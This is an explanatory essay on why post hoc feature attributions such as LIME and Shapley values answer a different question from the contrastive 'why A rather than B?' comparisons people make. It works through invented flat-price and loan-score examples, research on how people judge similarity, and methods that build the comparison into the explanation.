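# Why feature-level explanations of AI models often do not match how people compare things

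## What feature-level explanations report and how people compare

A feature-level explanation breaks one of an AI model's outputs into contributions from parts of the input, such as a person's income, a word in a sentence, or a patch of a photograph. Researchers developed these explanations for black-box models, whose inner workings users cannot see or follow. Most are post hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them by probing the model after training.

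People who use these models often want to compare two things. For example, a seller might ask why a model valued one flat above another. A standard explanation tool analyses the first flat by itself and returns something like "floor area +£50,000, location +£30,000". Both figures are relative to an average flat, so the seller learns why the first flat is expensive but not why it is more expensive than the second.

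Research on comparison suggests that people often compare things feature by feature, but they compare one particular thing with another, whereas a feature-level explanation usually compares the first thing with something other than the second. This mismatch is narrower than the common diagnosis, which is that models work with separate features while people take things in as wholes.

### What an attribution reports

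A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for how much it contributed to one output. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives the standard form, a vector with one entry per feature, and mentions other ways to explain a model, such as counterfactuals (what would have to change) and exemplars (similar cases). An attribution covers only one case by definition, and *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) still describes local attributions as the impact of a single input's features on a prediction.

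An attribution method measures each feature's contribution against a reference input called the baseline, and different methods use different baselines. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) starts from the average prediction, the figure one would give for a flat one knew nothing about. DeepLIFT, an earlier method for neural networks, starts from a reference input that the user picks as typical and uninformative. Changing the baseline changes the contributions, which matters when comparing two loan applicants.

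LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple linear model to a black box's behaviour near one input (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*). It first represents the input as a row of on/off switches for parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a message. It then makes many copies with some of the switches off, runs each copy through the black box, and gives more weight to copies closer to the original. Finally, it fits a linear model to the results, with a cap on how many parts can have a non-zero coefficient. The fit minimises the sum of π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² over the copies, where z is a copy, z′ is its row of switches, f is the black box, g is the linear model and π(z) is the weight for closeness.

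LIME's explanations are short and often useful. In one case, a classifier separated newsgroup posts on Christianity from posts on atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME traced a prediction to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. People could see from this one post that something was wrong, without comparing it to another. LIME's random sampling is a weakness, though opinions differ on how serious it is. Ribeiro and colleagues call the method fairly robust to sampling noise because of the weighting, while *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies sources of uncertainty in LIME's output that users should not overlook.

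Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders of switching the features from their baseline values to their actual ones. The example below uses two features and invented prices, in thousands of pounds. Flats A and B are on the same street, and A is larger.

| Features at their actual values | Flat A | Flat B |
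|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 300 | 300 |
| Floor area only | 340 | 310 |
| Location only | 320 | 320 |
| Both | 380 | 340 |

For flat A, switching floor area first adds 40, from 300 to 340. Switching it after location adds 60, from 320 to 380. The Shapley value is the mean of the two:

φ(area) = ½ [f(area) − f(baseline)] + ½ [f(area, location) − f(location)] = ½ (40) + ½ (60) = 50

Location gets ½ (20) + ½ (40) = 30, and the two values add up to 80, the difference between the average price and flat A's price. With more features, the formula becomes a weighted average over every subset of the other features. Thirty features have more than a billion subsets, so programs estimate the values from a sample of subsets.

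Lundberg and Lee proved that, among attributions that add up in this way, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The contributions must sum to the output (local accuracy), an absent feature must get zero (missingness), and if the model is changed so that a feature matters more, its contribution must not fall (consistency). LIME's usual settings violate local accuracy, consistency or both. The theorem is a strong reason to prefer Shapley values for explaining one output against one baseline, but it doesn't show whether the seller wanted that kind of explanation.

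The seller could ask for both flats' attributions and subtract one from the other, which works if the model is linear and the features are independent. Each Shapley value is then the feature's weight times its distance from the average, so subtracting flat B's value from flat A's cancels the average and leaves the weight times the difference between the flats. In the model for the invented flats, however, extra floor area is worth more in a good location. Flat B gets 15 for area and 25 for location, and subtracting these from flat A's values gives 35 for area and 5 for location. Because the two flats share a location, the whole gap of 40 comes from floor area, yet subtraction attributes an eighth of it to location.

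For images, a feature attribution is usually a heat map, also called a saliency map, that highlights the regions contributing to the prediction. LIME divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, greys out some of them to see how the prediction changes, and shows the patches that support a label. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to Google's Inception network and drew a separate map for each of the network's top three labels. They concede that no choice of patches can explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", because the tint covers every patch at once.

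### What the question asks for

The seller's question has the form "why P rather than Q?", which philosophers have studied closely. Q, the alternative that the question implies, is the contrast case (often called the "foil" in the literature). An answer that explains why P rather than Q is a contrastive explanation.

The philosopher Peter Lipton begins *Making a Difference* by observing that the same event needs different explanations depending on what it is compared with. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why India had one when other countries with a drought did not. India's failure to build up food reserves might explain that difference.

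Lipton's main example asks why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis, a disease that can follow untreated syphilis. Because it compares two people, it is a good model for comparing two flats. Explaining Smith's illness is not enough, since his having paresis did not rule out Jones having it too. David Lewis gave a better account, which is to cite a cause of the actual event that would not have been a cause of the alternative. Smith's syphilis passes this test even if Jones also had syphilis, because Smith's infection would not have been what made Jones ill. But if both men had syphilis, citing Smith's doesn't explain why he rather than Jones got paresis. Lipton proposes citing a cause that made the difference, something in Smith's history with no counterpart in Jones's.

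The location figure for flat A fails this standard in the same way as Lewis's account. Location did raise flat A's price, but it also raised flat B's.

Lipton acknowledges that real cases seldom differ in only one respect, and that he gives no rule for handling several differences with opposite effects, such as when one flat is larger but on a noisier road. He also suspects that the second case often stands in for a different outcome in the first. Someone who asks why Smith and not Jones fell ill may mainly want to know what would have been different about Smith had he stayed well. Likewise, the owner of the cheaper flat may care less about the neighbour's flat than about what would raise the price of their own.

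Miller (2018) brought this literature to AI researchers in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, which surveys more than 250 social science publications. Miller's main claim is that people want explanations relative to a contrast case, even when they do not state it. For example, "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since heat would explain both actions equally well. This matters for attribution in two ways. First, Miller argues that listing the causes of a decision is not enough to explain it, because a lay user may be unable to interpret them. Second, giving a complete explanation of each case does not use the contrast, because someone still has to find the difference.

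Miller states the leading claim very strongly, and some philosophers reject it. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom the survey discusses, hold that "why P?" can be a plain question with no implied contrast, typically asked out of curiosity, while contrastive questions tend to follow a surprise. Others, including Hitchcock and Strevens, argue that explaining a contrast is at least partly a matter of explaining the plain fact. Most of this dispute doesn't affect the seller's question, because the seller explicitly names the contrast case. The question fits a type that Van Bouwel and Weber identify, "why does object a have property P, while object b has property Q?"

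### How people find the difference

The evidence on how people find differences comes from psychology, and the classic account is Tversky's *Features of Similarity* (1977). Most earlier models represented objects as points in a space and dissimilarity as the distance between them. Distance is the same in both directions, and a direct route is never longer than a detour, but similarity judgements need not follow either rule. For example, Jamaica is like Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba was like Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not alike at all.

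Tversky's contrast model replaces points with sets of features:

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

Here A and B are the features of objects a and b. Features that both objects have raise the similarity S; features that only one of them has lower it. The function f measures how salient the features are, and the weights θ, α and β depend on the task. (The "contrast" in the name is between common and distinctive features, and has nothing to do with contrast cases.)

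The model accounts for asymmetric judgements of similarity. When people judge how similar a is to b, they focus on a, so a's own features count for more and α exceeds β. A less prominent object should therefore seem more similar to a prominent one than the prominent one seems to it. Of 69 Israeli students, 66 preferred the sentence "North Korea is similar to Red China" to its reverse. Two groups of 77 rated 21 pairs of countries, and the ratings were higher when the prominent country came second. The effect also appeared in a task that didn't involve opinions. Tversky and Yoav Cohen flashed pairs of block letters for about a millisecond each and asked 32 people whether the two were identical. People mistook one letter for the other 17.1% of the time when the standard letter contained the letter being judged, as E contains F, and 12.4% of the time when the letter being judged contained the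 standard. If this carries over to prices, "why is A more expensive than B?" and "why is B cheaper than A?" would direct people to different features, even though both questions are about the same price gap.

Simple counts of listed features can predict people's similarity ratings fairly well. One group of 48 people rated the similarity of every pair among 12 vehicles, and another 40 people listed the vehicles' features. The number of shared features correlated with rated similarity at 0.68, and the number of distinctive features at −0.36. The number of shared features alone thus accounts for a little under half of the variation in the ratings.

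Critics have challenged the notion of a feature itself. According to *On the similarity of features*, people identify features by judging similarity, so nobody can fix the list in advance. *Respects for Similarity* takes up Murphy and Medin's point that the weights shift with context and task, so there is no unique answer to how alike two things are. Tversky had partly allowed for this, describing the feature list as the product of an earlier step in which people extract what is relevant to the task. Even so, his formula shows that a comparison needs two sets of features as input, sorted into those the objects share and those they do not. An attribution for flat A covers only that flat, and it credits the street with £30,000 whether or not flat B is on the same street.

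The theory of structural alignment describes how people do this sorting. In this theory, people match two descriptions part by part, pairing things that have the same role. Gentner and Markman, in *Structural Alignment in Comparison*, illustrate it with two small drawings. In one, a circle sits above a square, and in the other, a square sits above a circle. Matching the relation "above" pairs the circle on top with the square on top. Their difference in shape is alignable because it lies on a dimension that both share. A triangle that appears in only one drawing is a nonalignable difference because it has no counterpart in the other. Between two flats, a difference in size, such as 80 square metres against 60, is alignable, while a wine cellar that only one of them has would normally be nonalignable.

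The theory implies, surprisingly, that differences should be easier to find between similar things. Gentner and Markman gave 32 students a sheet of 40 word pairs and five minutes to write one difference for as many pairs as they could. On average, the students wrote a difference for 11.44 similar pairs (such as hotel and motel) and 5.88 dissimilar ones (such as magazine and kitten). Nearly all of the gap came from alignable differences (8.97 against 3.88). The figures for nonalignable differences, 2.47 and 2.00, were too close to tell apart. In case the similar pairs had simply attracted more attention, the researchers ran a second experiment in which each of 48 students saw only one kind of pair. The average was still higher for similar pairs, at 18.42 against 13.79.

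Gentner and Markman (1997) argued that judging similarity and drawing an analogy are the same process. Estes and Hasson challenged the theory's claim that alignable differences are more salient than nonalignable ones, and Jameson, Gentner and colleagues (2005) responded in *Clarifying the Role of Alignability in Similarity Comparisons*. The listing experiments measured how easily people find a difference, which is not quite the same as how much it matters to them afterwards, so a difference that is harder to find, such as a wine cellar, could still decide a sale.

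### Side by side, or one at a time

Seeing two things together also changes which of their features affect people's judgments. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the bigger dictionary, but those who saw only one tended to offer more if it was the intact one. The evidence for this second preference was weak on its own (p = 0.1), but the reversal between the two conditions was clear.

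Psychologists call the two situations joint evaluation and separate evaluation. Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to judge alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary until they see a second dictionary's entry count, but a torn cover looks bad even on its own.

*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports an experiment with CD changers that tested this by giving some participants the missing information. One machine held 5 discs and had a sound distortion of 0.003%, while the other held 20 discs and had a distortion of 0.01%. People who saw only one machine would pay $212 for the low-distortion model and $256 for the larger one. People who saw both would pay more for the low-distortion model, $228 to $204. Other participants were also told that distortion ratings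 on the market ran from 0.002% to 0.012%. They would pay more for the low-distortion model whether they saw the machines separately ($222 to $177) or together ($222 to $186).

Students in a related study were in a position close to that of someone reading an attribution. Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate a single applicant from 0 to 10, based on her score on an unfamiliar exam. Students who knew only that the average score was 1,250 rated scores of 1,100 and 1,200 almost the same (4.56 and 4.71), and did the same for 1,300 and 1,400 (6.40 and 6.84). Students who knew the best and worst possible scores distinguished all four, with ratings ranging from 3.04 to 8.30.

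An attribution measured from the average prediction primarily shows whether a feature pushes a flat's predicted price up or down from that average. If the parallel holds, the attribution should help people tell an expensive flat from a cheap one, but help less in choosing between two expensive ones. The parallel is loose because an attribution also gives the size of each push, and nobody in these experiments saw an attribution.

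People do not always judge better with both options in view. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) discusses Sunstein's objection that full information is not full rationality. The attribute that stands out in a side-by-side comparison may not be the one that matters. A dictionary with twice the entries is heavier and slower to search, and for most uses it may be the worse buy. So even an explanation that answers the comparative question perfectly could draw a buyer's attention to the wrong attribute.

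### Is comparison holistic?

People who call human comparison holistic can mean that we perceive a whole before its parts, that we match relations instead of isolated attributes, or that we weigh every consideration at once. The evidence for each of these claims is quite different.

Decent evidence suggests that people perceive shapes as wholes. Tversky, whose model is the standard feature-based account, wrote that lists of components are not enough for visual forms and that one must add global properties such as symmetry and connectedness. His own data support this. He used eight pairs of geometric figures in which one figure had better overall form, a property of the whole figure rather than of any one line. For every pair, most of the 69 participants preferred to say that the worse figure resembled the better one. However, Tversky treated global properties as additional features. On that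 reading, the finding counts against explanations made of small patches, as does the sepia photograph, but is compatible with explanations that use larger features.

The evidence that people match relations is stronger, since the alignment experiments are hard to explain if people only check independent attributes. But many of the differences people write down after aligning two things are single dimensions that could go in a table. In Gentner and Markman's first experiment, the most common differences for similar pairs concerned parts (18%), function (17%), size (8%) and location (6%), with power source, age and temperature further down.

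The idea that people weigh everything at once has the least support. Hsee and colleagues state that people in joint evaluation can easily compare options one attribute at a time, citing earlier work by Tversky and by Russo and Dosher. Their own experiments recorded prices and ratings, so they show which attributes counted but not the order in which people looked at them. Still, the prices fit poorly with the idea that people weigh everything at once. The distortion rating was on the page in every condition, but it did not outweigh the other attributes when people had no second machine or market range to compare it with.

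Judging options separately is no more comprehensive than comparing them. Hsee (1998) found that when people judged dinner sets separately, they valued a set of 24 intact pieces above a set with 31 intact pieces, including the same 24, and a few broken ones. The preference reversed when they saw the two sets together. Hsee's explanation is that people can easily judge whether a set has broken pieces but not how many pieces it should have. This is simpler than supposing that an overall impression overrode arithmetic, though perhaps it did. Miller's survey fits with Hsee's finding, since it reports that people rarely want the complete cause of an event and tend to settle on one or two causes out of many.

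Flats, loans and job candidates come with named attributes, so a short account of the attributes on which two of them differ would suit how people mostly compare them. Photographs are harder to explain this way, because the feature that matters may not be located in any one region of the image.

Recent data complicate this by showing that people disagree with one another. Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, had 115 people make 25 choices each, or 2,875 in all. Each choice showed two pairs of items, in words, pictures or a mixture, and asked which pair was more similar. The researchers then tested 12 embedding models, which turn words or images into lists of numbers and measure similarity between the lists. Text models matched people's choices 57% to 69% of the time. Models that handle both text and images matched them 52.2% to 56.5% of the time, little better than chance.

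People did not agree with each other very well either. In the 161 comparisons that exactly two people answered, the two gave the same answer in 85, or 52.8%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.056. A similar measure was 0.077 for comparisons with three answers. Li and colleagues emphasise that 75.7% of the comparisons with several answers had a majority, but this is weak evidence of agreement, because a vote between two options always has a majority unless it is tied. The disagreement also limits how well any model can score. If two people agree only 52.8% of the time, even a predictor that always gave the more popular answer would match at most about 62% of individual choices.

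The materials may be part of the reason. Li and colleagues paired words at random, and most random pairs, such as "magazine" and "kitten", share few dimensions on which to compare them. The platform recorded choices and response times but not how people reached their choices, so the data cannot show whether anyone compared the words holistically. The data do make it doubtful that people judge loosely related things in one way that an explanation could match.

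### Faithfulness and forward simulation

One of the two measures of explanation quality that matter most here is faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that only a complete description of the model could be completely faithful, so they settle for local fidelity, which requires the explanation to correspond to the model's behaviour near the input in question. LIME's fitting error measures the gap between the model's outputs and those of its linear approximation over the weighted copies of that input.

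Forward simulation tests how well people can predict a model's output. Participants study some explanations, see an input, and predict what the model will output, and the experimenter counts how often they are right. *Interpretability*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes the idea behind the test as the degree to which a human can consistently predict a model's result, a definition taken from Kim, Khanna and Koyejo.

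A faithful explanation can still leave people unable to predict what the model will do. One obvious reason is length. Ribeiro and colleagues write that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to an output, no user can reasonably be expected to understand why the model produced it, even if every weight can be inspected. Short explanations can also lead to wrong predictions. Flat A, for example, has exact Shapley values of 50 for area and 30 for location. A reader asked what the model would charge for the same flat in an average location would naturally subtract 30 from 380 and answer 350, but the model's price is 340. The explanation is correct, but the 30 is an average over the two orders in which area and location can be switched, and the reader has used it as the effect of one particular change.

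The newsgroup classifier can also illustrate the opposite failure. The word "Posting" occurred in 22% of its training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Suppose people were given an explanation in which the classifier recognises arguments against religion. As long as posts with such arguments also tended to carry the "Posting" header, people would predict the labels rather well but be wrong about the reason. Their predictions could become much less accurate if the headers were removed, which is one reason to test people on altered inputs as well as ordinary ones.

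Neither faithfulness nor forward simulation involves a contrast case unless someone adds one. A heat map or a set of Shapley values can score well on faithfulness for flat A even if the calculation never includes flat B. Adding a contrast case is at least straightforward in forward simulation, where the experimenter can show people both flats and ask which one the model will price higher, and by how much.

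## Two loan applicants: explaining why one scored higher

Suppose a lender's model scores loan applicants by multiplying their income, in tens of thousands of pounds, by their years of employment. Applicant A earns £40,000 and has been employed for 2 years, so A scores 4 × 2 = 8. Applicant B earns £20,000 and has been employed for 3 years, so B scores 2 × 3 = 6. With a formula this simple, B can see why A scored higher. A earns twice as much, which more than makes up for A's shorter employment.

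If the model were a black box, the lender might compute Shapley values for each applicant and subtract B's from A's. For the two flats in the previous section, subtraction gave some of the credit to location, which both flats shared. For the two applicants, the error is worse because subtraction reverses the direction of a feature's effect.

### Subtracting explanations, or changing the baseline

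The baseline is an applicant with no income and no employment, who scores 0. Giving this applicant A's income changes nothing, because 4 × 0 = 0, and adding A's years then raises the score by 8. In the opposite order, the years add nothing and the income adds 8. Averaging the two orders gives each feature ½ (0) + ½ (8) = 4. The same steps for B give 3 and 3, so subtracting B's values from A's gives +1 for income and +1 for years. These add up to the gap of 2, but the +1 for years implies that A's employment record helped A to beat B, even though A has worked for less time.

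The alternative is to use B as the baseline and switch each feature from B's value to A's.

| Income | Years | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (B's) | 3 (B's) | 6 |
| 4 (A's) | 3 (B's) | 12 |
| 2 (B's) | 2 (A's) | 4 |
| 4 (A's) | 2 (A's) | 8 |

Switching income adds 6 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second. Switching years takes away 2 or 4.

φ(income) = ½ (12 − 6) + ½ (8 − 4) = +5

φ(years) = ½ (4 − 6) + ½ (8 − 12) = −3

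These also add up to 2, and they match what B could see from the formula.

The two methods agree for any additive model, not only linear ones. In an additive model, the score is a sum of separate functions of each feature, such as g(income) + h(years). Subtraction again cancels the baseline and leaves g(4) − g(2) for income, the same result as switching from B's income to A's. If the lender added income and years instead of multiplying them, both methods would give +2 for income and −1 for years. Rankings that add up weighted criteria are also additive, so subtraction is safe for them.

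The two methods differ because of interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. *InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) recommends a form of the Shapley value that makes this easy to see. This form splits the model's output into a part for each feature alone and a part for each combination of features. A feature's Shapley value is its own part plus an equal share of every combination it belongs to. Measured from zero, the loan formula has no single-feature parts, since neither income nor years is worth anything without the other. All of A's 8 points and B's 6 belong to the combination, so each total is split equally between income and years, whatever the applicants' circumstances. Measured from B, A's income alone is worth +6, A's years alone −2, and the combination −2. Giving each feature half of the combination yields +5 for income and −3 for years.

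Zero is a harsh baseline for subtraction, which often does better with others. If the baseline is an applicant with an income of 3 and 3 years of employment, subtraction gives +5.5 and −3.5, which have the right signs and nearly the right sizes. Taking the logarithm of the score keeps the applicants in the same order and turns the multiplication into addition, so the two methods then agree for any baseline above zero. But someone studying a black box seldom knows whether such a scale exists.

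### Choosing the baseline to fit the question

*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) proposes making the choice of baseline part of the question. It starts from a disagreement between methods that are each supposed to compute the one correct set of Shapley values, yet give different answers for the same input even when computed exactly. One example is a model for a removals company that recommends hiring every man and no women. For a man who is good at lifting, one method gave being male a contribution of 0.50 and two others gave it 0.10. SHAP, in the formulation Merrick and Taly tested, gave 0.05 to being male and 0.05 to lifting, although the model ignores lifting, so an auditor using those numbers would miss half of the model's reliance on sex. This happened because all the good lifters in the example's data were men, and SHAP filled in the missing feature by averaging over people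 who shared the known one.

Merrick and Taly traced most of these differences to the reference cases each method uses to fill in missing features. They showed that, for every method they examined except SHAP's version, the attribution is an average of simpler ones, each comparing the input with a single reference case. The income and years calculation with B as the baseline is one of these simpler attributions. So an ordinary attribution is already a comparison, but usually with reference cases set by the software. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar and colleagues (2020) phrase the usual question as "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", where E(f(x)) is the average prediction. They add that there may be no possible case whose prediction equals that average.

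Merrick and Taly's procedure has three steps: formulate, approximate and explain. The person who wants the explanation first states a contrastive question, which determines the reference cases. For example, a student who got a B+ from grading software should have their work compared with work that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with everyone's. The software then estimates Shapley values against a sample of those references. Finally, it summarises the results with confidence intervals.

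Merrick and Taly tried this on a model trained on data from the lender Lending Club. The model used five features to predict whether borrowers would default. They set the threshold so that the model accepted 15% of applications, and picked a high-income borrower it rejected, with a score of 0.28. The table shows each feature's contribution to that score, measured against all applicants and against accepted applicants only.

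| Reference cases | Average score | Credit score | Address | Income | Recently opened accounts | Debt-to-income ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applicants | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Recently opened accounts contribute most in both rows, so both comparisons give the same main reason. But credit score, income and debt contribute nothing in the comparison with everybody, and a combined 0.07 in the comparison with people who got loans. That is about a third of the total, and a rejected borrower would want to know about it when deciding what to work on.

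Averaging over a group can also hide a feature's effect. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, Merrick and Taly found that the hour of the day had a tiny average contribution, yet it was the largest contributor in more than 60% of the individual comparisons. Its positive and negative contributions largely cancelled out. A comparison with one named case avoids this problem and the error that comes from sampling references. But a lender can hardly explain B's score by disclosing A's finances, which is a practical reason to compare B with a group.

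Another advantage of using the second case as the baseline is that a feature on which the two cases agree always gets zero, because switching it changes nothing. For the two flats, this correctly attributes the whole gap to floor area. The result is also symmetrical, even if people's own comparisons are not. Explaining B's score with A as the baseline gives −5 and +3, the same numbers with the signs reversed.

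### What one explanation reveals about another applicant

An explanation of A's score may not help a lender work out how the model would treat a slightly different applicant. Bilodeau and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; final version in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2024) that using attributions to infer a model's behavior can be no better than random guessing. The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks. Completeness is the local accuracy condition from the previous section. A method is linear if, roughly, the attributions for a sum of models are the sums of the models' attributions. The models must also come from a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

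A model with one feature shows how this can happen. Suppose two lenders score people on income alone, and both give 0 points for no income and 8 points for an income of 4. The first lender's score is twice the income. The second lender's score rises to 12 at an income of 3, then falls by 4 points for each further unit. For an applicant with an income of 4, completeness requires income's contribution to be 8 under both lenders, because that is the whole difference from the baseline. But if the applicant's income rises to 5, the first score goes up to 10 and the second drops to 4. The explanation is correct for both lenders, but because it is identical, the applicant can't use it to work out whether a pay rise would help. Linearity extends the problem to models with many features.

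So an explanation of A's score that uses an average applicant as the baseline doesn't reliably show how the model scores B. Using B as the baseline solves this for B's current score, because the calculation then includes that score. But predictions based on the result may still be wrong for a third applicant, or for B after a small pay rise. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out, which can work better than more complicated attribution methods. B could ask for two extra scores, one with A's income (12) and one with A's years (4), which would be more informative than any of the Shapley values above.

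Enouen and Liu accept the theorem but think the real weakness is that a single Shapley value describes one point, while the theorem concerns behaviour over a range of values, such as whether moving income up or down would raise the score. Someone who computes Shapley values at many incomes, with the other features fixed, can answer such questions easily. For the second lender above, income's Shapley value falls from 8 to 4 as income goes from 4 to 5, which reveals the decline. This is a fair defence of Shapley values as a mathematical tool, but it doesn't help an applicant who receives one set of numbers in a letter.

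Enouen and Liu see interactions as the real weakness. They proved that Shapley values can answer every question about a class of models only if the models in it have no interactions. As a practical test, they suggest training an additive model on the same data. If it matches the black box's accuracy, people can generally trust Shapley values for that dataset. Simple models of this kind often match the best black boxes on data in tables, like loan applications. But some of those simple models include interactions between pairs of features, and one such interaction was enough to make subtraction misleading in the income and years example.

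Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a broader negative result in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They take all the models that could have produced a given prediction and keep only those that would also have produced the given explanation. They count the explanation as informative if the remaining set is less complex, by a standard measure from learning theory, and not merely smaller. By this definition, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees in general but informative about shallow ones. Counterfactual explanations are also uninformative about differentiable functions in general, but become informative if there is a limit on how fast the function can change.

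Günther and colleagues conclude that current post hoc explanations are meaningless unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable for similar inputs. They doubt that such explanations could satisfy the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. "Meaningless" seems too strong for a lender's actual model, because the result depends on treating every decision tree as possible, however jagged, and people usually know something about how a model was built. An applicant may not, though, and could reasonably ask the lender for that assurance. Enouen and Liu's test is one way to provide it.

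### Systems that explain a preference between two items

Some systems build the comparison into the explanation from the start. *Comparative Explanations* (Chakraborty, Wirth and Seifert, 2025) presents MOLONE, a method for people who help a program search for a good design by repeatedly choosing between two candidates. The program learns one model that predicts each candidate's outcomes from its inputs, and another that predicts how much the person will like those outcomes. MOLONE samples points close to each candidate to measure how sensitive the two models are there to each input and outcome, then compares the two candidates' importance scores. It lists anything more important for candidate A than for candidate B in a table as a reason to choose A, and anything less important as a reason against. MOLONE makes no recommendation, because its designers want people to weigh the reasons themselves.

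This still compares two separate explanations, and the loan formula shows how that could mislead. An extra unit of income adds 2 points near A, because A has worked for 2 years, and 3 points near B. An extra year of work adds 4 points near A and 2 near B. A rule that treats higher local importance as a reason in favour would list years as a reason to prefer A and income as a reason to prefer B, when in fact income favours A and years favour B. Sensitivity measures how much the score would change if a feature changed, and B's score is more sensitive to income partly because B has worked for longer.

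MOLONE nonetheless did well in its designers' tests, which used standard mathematical problems with known answers. A simulated chooser that followed the importance scores did about as well on average as one that always picked the better option. It generally beat choosers that chose wrongly 18% to 31% of the time, though on one problem the chooser with the 18% error rate did equally well.

The user study had five participants, all AI researchers. They made ten choices without explanations and then ten with them, on an artificial problem where the goal was to maximise the total of the first three outcomes. Their mean utility was 1.69 without explanations and 1.83 with them, which matched the simulated perfect chooser. Chakraborty and colleagues report the difference as statistically significant and conclude that explanations improve decisions. The study is weak evidence for this. The same five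 people did both tasks, always in the same order, so practice could account for some or all of the improvement. Even without explanations, they could see each candidate's outcomes and could have picked the better one by adding up three numbers. The study also compared MOLONE only with no explanation, so it didn't test whether comparative explanations work better than ordinary ones.

Recommender systems provide better evidence on that last point. In *Why This, Not That?*, Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues (2026) explain why a recommender ranks one item above another by finding a set of items in the user's history whose removal would reverse the order. In an example with an invented user, the system ranks *Alien* above *Braveheart*. Removing *Halloween*, *Forbidden Planet* and *Brazil* from the user's history puts *Braveheart* ahead. Other films about space, such as *Apollo 13*, matter much less.

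Varasteh and colleagues tried two versions of a formula that scores each item in the user's history. The formula multiplies the item's support for the higher-ranked recommendation by one minus its support for the lower-ranked one. The first version takes both support scores from LXR, an existing tool trained to explain single recommendations. The second trains the scoring network on pairs of recommendations, so that it learns which history items separate the two. The table compares both versions with LXR's explanation of the higher-ranked recommendation alone. Each cell gives the share of users for whom the method found a reversal, followed by the average number of items it had to remove.

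| Recommender and dataset | Higher item only | Two explanations combined | One explanation learned for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, MovieLens | 72%, 33 | 65%, 31 | 80%, 24 |
| Matrix factorisation, Yahoo Music | 78%, 11 | 63%, 10 | 81%, 7 |
| Matrix factorisation, Pinterest | 74%, 11 | 64%, 11 | 77%, 9 |
| Variational autoencoder, MovieLens | 82%, 30 | 82%, 30 | 92%, 21 |
| Variational autoencoder, Yahoo Music | 73%, 14 | 73%, 12 | 83%, 9 |
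| Variational autoencoder, Pinterest | 74%, 15 | 77%, 13 | 78%, 12 |

Learning one explanation for the pair worked best in every row. Combining two separate explanations was often no better than ignoring the lower-ranked item, and with matrix factorisation it found reversals for fewer users than ignoring that item did on all three datasets. The pairwise method also beat the other methods that Varasteh and colleagues tested, except for the variational autoencoder on Pinterest, where an older method called ACCENT found reversals for 86% of users by removing 9 items on average. This exception fits the pattern because ACCENT also works on the gap between the two items' scores.

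These explanations may still be hard to use. On MovieLens, the pairwise method had to remove more than 20 films on average, which is too many to list in a sentence. Many of the films were very popular, and many users might not be satisfied to hear that the ranking would change if they had never watched *Titanic*. When Varasteh and colleagues excluded the most popular 15% of items from the explanations, the share of Yahoo Music users with a reversal fell from 87.3% to 24% for matrix factorisation. They plan to test the explanations on people but have not yet done so.

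A single score from a language reward model has no clear meaning. The model scores a chatbot's possible answers to a prompt, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot towards answers people prefer. The reward model usually learns from pairs of answers, and the difference between their scores determines the predicted chance that people will prefer one to the other. Adding 10 to every score would not change these predictions, so a list of contributions to one answer's score would be hard to interpret.

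*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) explains why a reward model prefers one answer to another by rewriting the answers. The method uses 15 attributes, such as helpfulness, harmlessness, clarity and verbosity. For each attribute, a language model finds the relevant words, then rewrites the preferred answer to make it worse on that attribute or the rejected answer to make it better. The reward model scores each new version against the other original answer, which shows whether the change is enough to flip the preference. In one example, a user wanted advice about school exams. Making the preferred answer vague lowered its score but left it ahead, while making it encourage cheating put it behind.

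Like the extra scores that B could ask for, these are direct tests of the model, so the impossibility theorem doesn't apply to them. Their weakness is that the attributes used in the rewriting overlap. For example, an answer that encourages cheating is both more harmful and less appropriate, so a flip doesn't show which attribute the reward model responded to. Jiang and colleagues tested the method on three reward models and three datasets, with 150 pairs of answers from each dataset. They measured how often the rewrites included a flip, how close they stayed to the original and how varied they were. These are sensible requirements, but meeting them doesn't show that a reader would understand the reward model any better.

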